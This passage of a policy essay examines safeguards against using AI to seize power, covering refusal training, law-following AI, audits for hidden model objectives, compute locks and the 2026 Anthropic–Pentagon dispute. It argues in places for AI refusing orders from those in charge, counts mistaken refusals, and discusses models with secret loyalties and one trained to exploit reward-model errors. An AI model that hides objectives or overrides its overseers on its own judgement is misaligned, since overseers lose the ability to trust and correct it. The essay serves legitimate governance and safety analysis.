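Officials can also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. A ban on "fully autonomous" weapons still allows a system in which an officer approves each target, but an officer who approves 1,000 targets an hour has 3.6 seconds for each. The records would show this, because an officer who rejects almost no targets is probably not checking them.

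Secret surveillance is hard to notice. In 2013, a contractor named Edward Snowden leaked evidence that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of people, which is how Americans learned of it. If AI did most of the surveillance, fewer people would know enough to leak evidence of it.

### Limits built into the AI

Developers can also train an AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and is used in its training. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the order comes from Anthropic.

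The constitution gives Claude three tests of whether power is legitimate. The first is whether people gain it by a fair process, such as winning an election, or by fraud and coercion. The second is whether courts, voters and a free press can still hold them to account, and the third is whether they act openly or rely on secrecy. Claude must refuse to help with the most extreme attempts to take control of a society, whatever the circumstances.

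Claude's refusal could restore some of the protection that disappears when machines replace soldiers. But the constitution also asks Claude not to deceive its legitimate overseers or resist retraining, with good reason, since an AI that resists correction would be dangerous if its values were wrong. The people who can retrain Claude could therefore remove its refusal. Anthropic also trains some specialised models that the constitution doesn't fully fit, and anyone planning a coup would be more interested in a military model than in a public chatbot.

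In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their users order them not to, particularly when the agents work for a government. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their user and will break the law if they can get away with it. Under their proposal, the law would place duties on AI without having to give it legal rights.

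The two approaches differ in who writes the rules. Under O'Keefe's proposal, elected legislators write most of them and courts interpret them. This is more democratic than letting a company's staff write the rules, but it gives little protection against a ruler who can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament, with many opponents under arrest and armed Nazis in the chamber, passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. An AI designed to obey the law would have had to obey the laws that cabinet made. An AI designed to assess whether power was legitimate might have refused, but then Germans would have depended on the political judgement of whoever trained it.

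A law-following AI also needs a rule for orders that may or may not be legal. A president's lawyers can write an opinion that a doubtful order is lawful, and a court may take months to reject it. Until the court rules, the AI could refuse the most serious of these orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd or close a parliament, and carry out the rest.

Letting an AI refuse orders weakens protection mainly because it will refuse some by mistake. If an army gives its AI 100,000 orders a day and the AI wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000, commanders have to deal with 100 mistaken refusals every day. An enemy could cause more of them, for example by planting false evidence that a general is planning a coup. People would have to be ready to do the refused work themselves, which is another reason to keep some of them trained.

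Inspectors could test whether the limits work by giving the AI realistic unlawful orders during military exercises, though it might recognise the test. They should also check that the model in the weapons is the same one they tested. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights would reveal a swap, as long as the inspectors take it themselves.

### Dividing control

The earlier example of a seizure of power suggests that a few independent holders of powerful AI may be safer than one or a thousand. An army might buy from several suppliers, while the legislature, the courts and the public auditor each have AI good enough to check the government's contracts and orders. This would make their work slower and more complicated, and increase the risk of theft.

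Having several suppliers can also make misuse more likely. Suppose each company has a 20 per cent chance of being willing to help a president with illegal surveillance. If five suppliers can all do the same job and decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 67 per cent. The army would be safer if each supplier had a different job that the others couldn't take over, such as running the weapons, the communications or the log of orders. But then one supplier's failure could stop everything in a war.

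Inspectors also have to look for secret loyalties. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test of whether such a search could work. Researchers trained a model with a hidden aim, which was to exploit known errors in the software that scores AI answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

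A government that only rents an AI over the internet may be unable to tell whom the AI serves. The test was easier than a real inspection, because the teams knew there was something to find and whoever hid it did not have better AI than they did. If inspectors missed a secret loyalty, the first sign of it might be a coup. If the government kept older models from before any possible tampering, it could at least switch to one of those.

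In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider a bigger choice, whether a government should merge its leading AI companies into one project. This happens in the fictional scenario in which Nathan Reeves takes power. A single project would pool the Western companies' chips and end the race among them, which might leave more time for safety. But it might also alarm China into racing harder. The project could be more secure, because the government would help guard it, or less secure, because spies would have one very valuable target.

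Davidson and Hadshar find it hard to say whether a merger would help or hurt in these respects, but they are more confident that it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to offer the public good AI and can expose one another's misconduct, while a merged project could keep its best AI for itself. They tentatively conclude that merging would be a mistake. Having several projects stops being a safeguard if one company gets far ahead or the companies start to act as one, so regulators should watch for mergers, shared ownership and a growing gap between the best model and the second best.

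### Inspectors in the building

Under Amodei's September plan, outside evaluators would have much the same access as a company's own employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei says that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord on superintelligence has advocated similar steps across the industry.

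This weakens protection very little, though it adds a few more people who could leak secrets. The greater risk is that the evaluators come to depend on the company. Karpf asks who will pay them and how much, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid a fifth of that would sooner or later apply for a job at the company they are supposed to check. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He objects more generally to letting the industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well.

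These are good reasons to put the evaluators under a public regulator rather than do without them. The regulator could choose them, pay them from a charge on the companies, and make them wait two years before taking a job in the industry. They would also need the right to publish without the companies' permission. If they never publish criticism, or often leave to join the companies they inspected, they have probably lost their independence.

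To prevent a seizure of power, evaluators need to know who inside an AI company uses its strongest models and for what, as well as how the models behave. A model could pass every safety test while the chief executive used an unmonitored copy to plan a takeover. Amodei has suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Evaluators could check whether a company keeps the second promise by examining its records.

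### Public ownership

Some people think no private company should own something a country's safety depends on. The US Congress applied this view to nuclear weapons in 1946, when it gave a civilian commission control of the materials and factories. A publicly owned AI would have no shareholders, and a legislature would set its budget. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders have argued for "public AI", which public institutions would build and run openly. An early example is Apertus, an open model that Swiss universities released in 2025 along with details of its training data.

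Apertus is much weaker than a frontier model, so it offers little protection against a great power. It could be more useful as a check on those who control the AI, since a court or a local newspaper can use it without depending on a company or a minister. Public ownership of frontier models would need far more money, and it would put the best AI and the army under the same government. A board that answers to several parties in the legislature might prevent abuse. That safeguard would be failing if a president dismissed the board's members or gave his own staff unmonitored access to the AI.

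### Defences without a central controller

Some defences give nobody much power over anyone else. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that make defence easier, especially those that work without a central authority. He calls this programme defensive acceleration, or d/acc, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains have helped its people resist conquest and govern themselves.

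His examples include air filters, early detection of epidemics, secure software and mathematical proofs that code works. He also likes Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, so one political side cannot easily control which notes appear.

This approach largely avoids the Trust premise, because a school's air filter protects the children whatever the government thinks of their parents. But it doesn't protect them from a missile. Many of these defences also spread slowly, because each buyer pays the full cost while everyone nearby shares the benefit. Public money would help. A government could measure progress by how many schools have clean air and how many hospitals run secure software, rather than by how many inventions it has funded.

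Buterin accepts that defensive technology may not be enough if very powerful AI arrives soon. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), he proposes making the users, operators and developers of AI liable for the harm it causes. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's chips without switching off everyone else's.

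This is still a central control, although it would be hard to use for favouritism. Any of the three bodies could stop the world's AI by refusing to sign, which might be dangerous if defences depended on AI. A state that secretly made chips without the lock would have a large advantage during a pause. Unexplained electricity use or missing chip-making equipment might reveal the secret production, but perhaps not in time.

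### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company could limit its own government's use of AI. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

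| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | It asks Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses"; Anthropic drops most of its limits but keeps these two |
| 24 February 2026 | Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gives the company three days to agree |
| 27 February | Donald Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
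| Early March | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, DC |
| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks the measures before it |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
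| 13 October | Anthropic asks all the judges of that court to rehear the case |

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it disagreed.

The Pentagon objected to depending on a company that might interfere in a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it for permission before making an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief in Washington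 supporting the government. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose whichever supplier it likes, but the government had gone much further. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* gives the example of Trump's order, which would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage military systems, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so.

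The government's conduct weakened its case. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude, a step that would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could shut down Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged update.

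The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the Pentagon's second designation, made under a 2018 supply-chain law. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. In their view, the president and the defence secretary have to weigh such risks.

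The two courts gave different weight to Claude's refusals. In California, the government cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found nothing malicious in the incident, and noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the version for national security users. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the Washington judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their decision when Congress's words suggest it had different threats in mind.

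Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. The military can exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the wider bans covering other agencies and unrelated business with contractors are unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal. By 20 November, the full court in Washington had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

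### What the dispute says about company vetoes

Anthropic was a partial check on the state. It refused the Pentagon, a court protected it from the broadest penalties, and Americans learned what the Pentagon had asked for. They might never have found out if the army had built its own AI.

But Anthropic only stopped the Pentagon from using Claude without limits. At the February meeting, Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties for refusing would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and a smaller company might give in without telling anyone. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning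 that the Washington decision exposes other firms to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

The government also has a stronger argument than its conduct suggests. Nobody elected Anthropic, and people who like its two limits might not like the next company's. The owner of an AI company who also has factories in China could refuse to let an army use the company's AI to defend Taiwan. If that company had a large lead and only its AI could counter an enemy's, the refusal could leave a country exposed. The more accurate the Need premise is, the more dangerous a company's veto becomes, and the more reason a government has to take it away.

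Congress could resolve much of this by putting the two limits into law. The Pentagon could then demand AI for "all lawful uses" without gaining the power to monitor everyone, and a company would not have to decide alone what the military may do. Officials could still break the law, so courts and inspectors would need access to the military's records. Until Congress acts, the limits depend on which supplier the Pentagon chooses and how much that supplier is willing to lose by insisting on them.

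### The proposals of autumn 2026

The main proposals that autumn dealt more with companies than with governments. In his November essay, Amodei lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Unlike his June proposals, none of these would restrict the government's own use of AI.

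Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

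The court requirement is convenient for a company that sells AI, and once a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent. But a government that could block models on its own authority could use that power against a company that criticised it, and Lin had just found that the Trump administration punished Anthropic for its criticism. A better rule might let a regulator immediately block a model for a few weeks, then require the regulator to justify the decision to a judge. The rule could also lower the standard of proof from an imminent catastrophe to a serious risk of one.

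In "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham has indicated these international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

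Human control of AI isn't enough for the Trust premise, since Reeves, in the fictional coup, is a human in full control of his AI. To protect people from someone like him, the compact would have to require several people with independent authority to share control of the most dangerous systems, and let inspectors confirm that they do.

Five days before Burnham's announcement, Axios started an argument over whether people should stay in control. Its "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will" (November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human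 oversight.

In Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI" (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less so for an army or a ministry. Choosing a target, ranking suspects and drafting a budget are all tasks, and an AI that did all of them would do much of the work of governing. One way to tell the difference is whether officials can overrule the AI and still get the work done, and how often they overrule it.

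An AI that refuses to help with a coup makes a political decision against the wishes of the human in charge. A rule that humans must always have control would, if read strictly, forbid this refusal, even though the refusal might be the last obstacle to a dictator. Legislators could decide in advance who may overrule the AI when it refuses an order. This could be a court or a legislative committee, but it should not be the person who gave the order.
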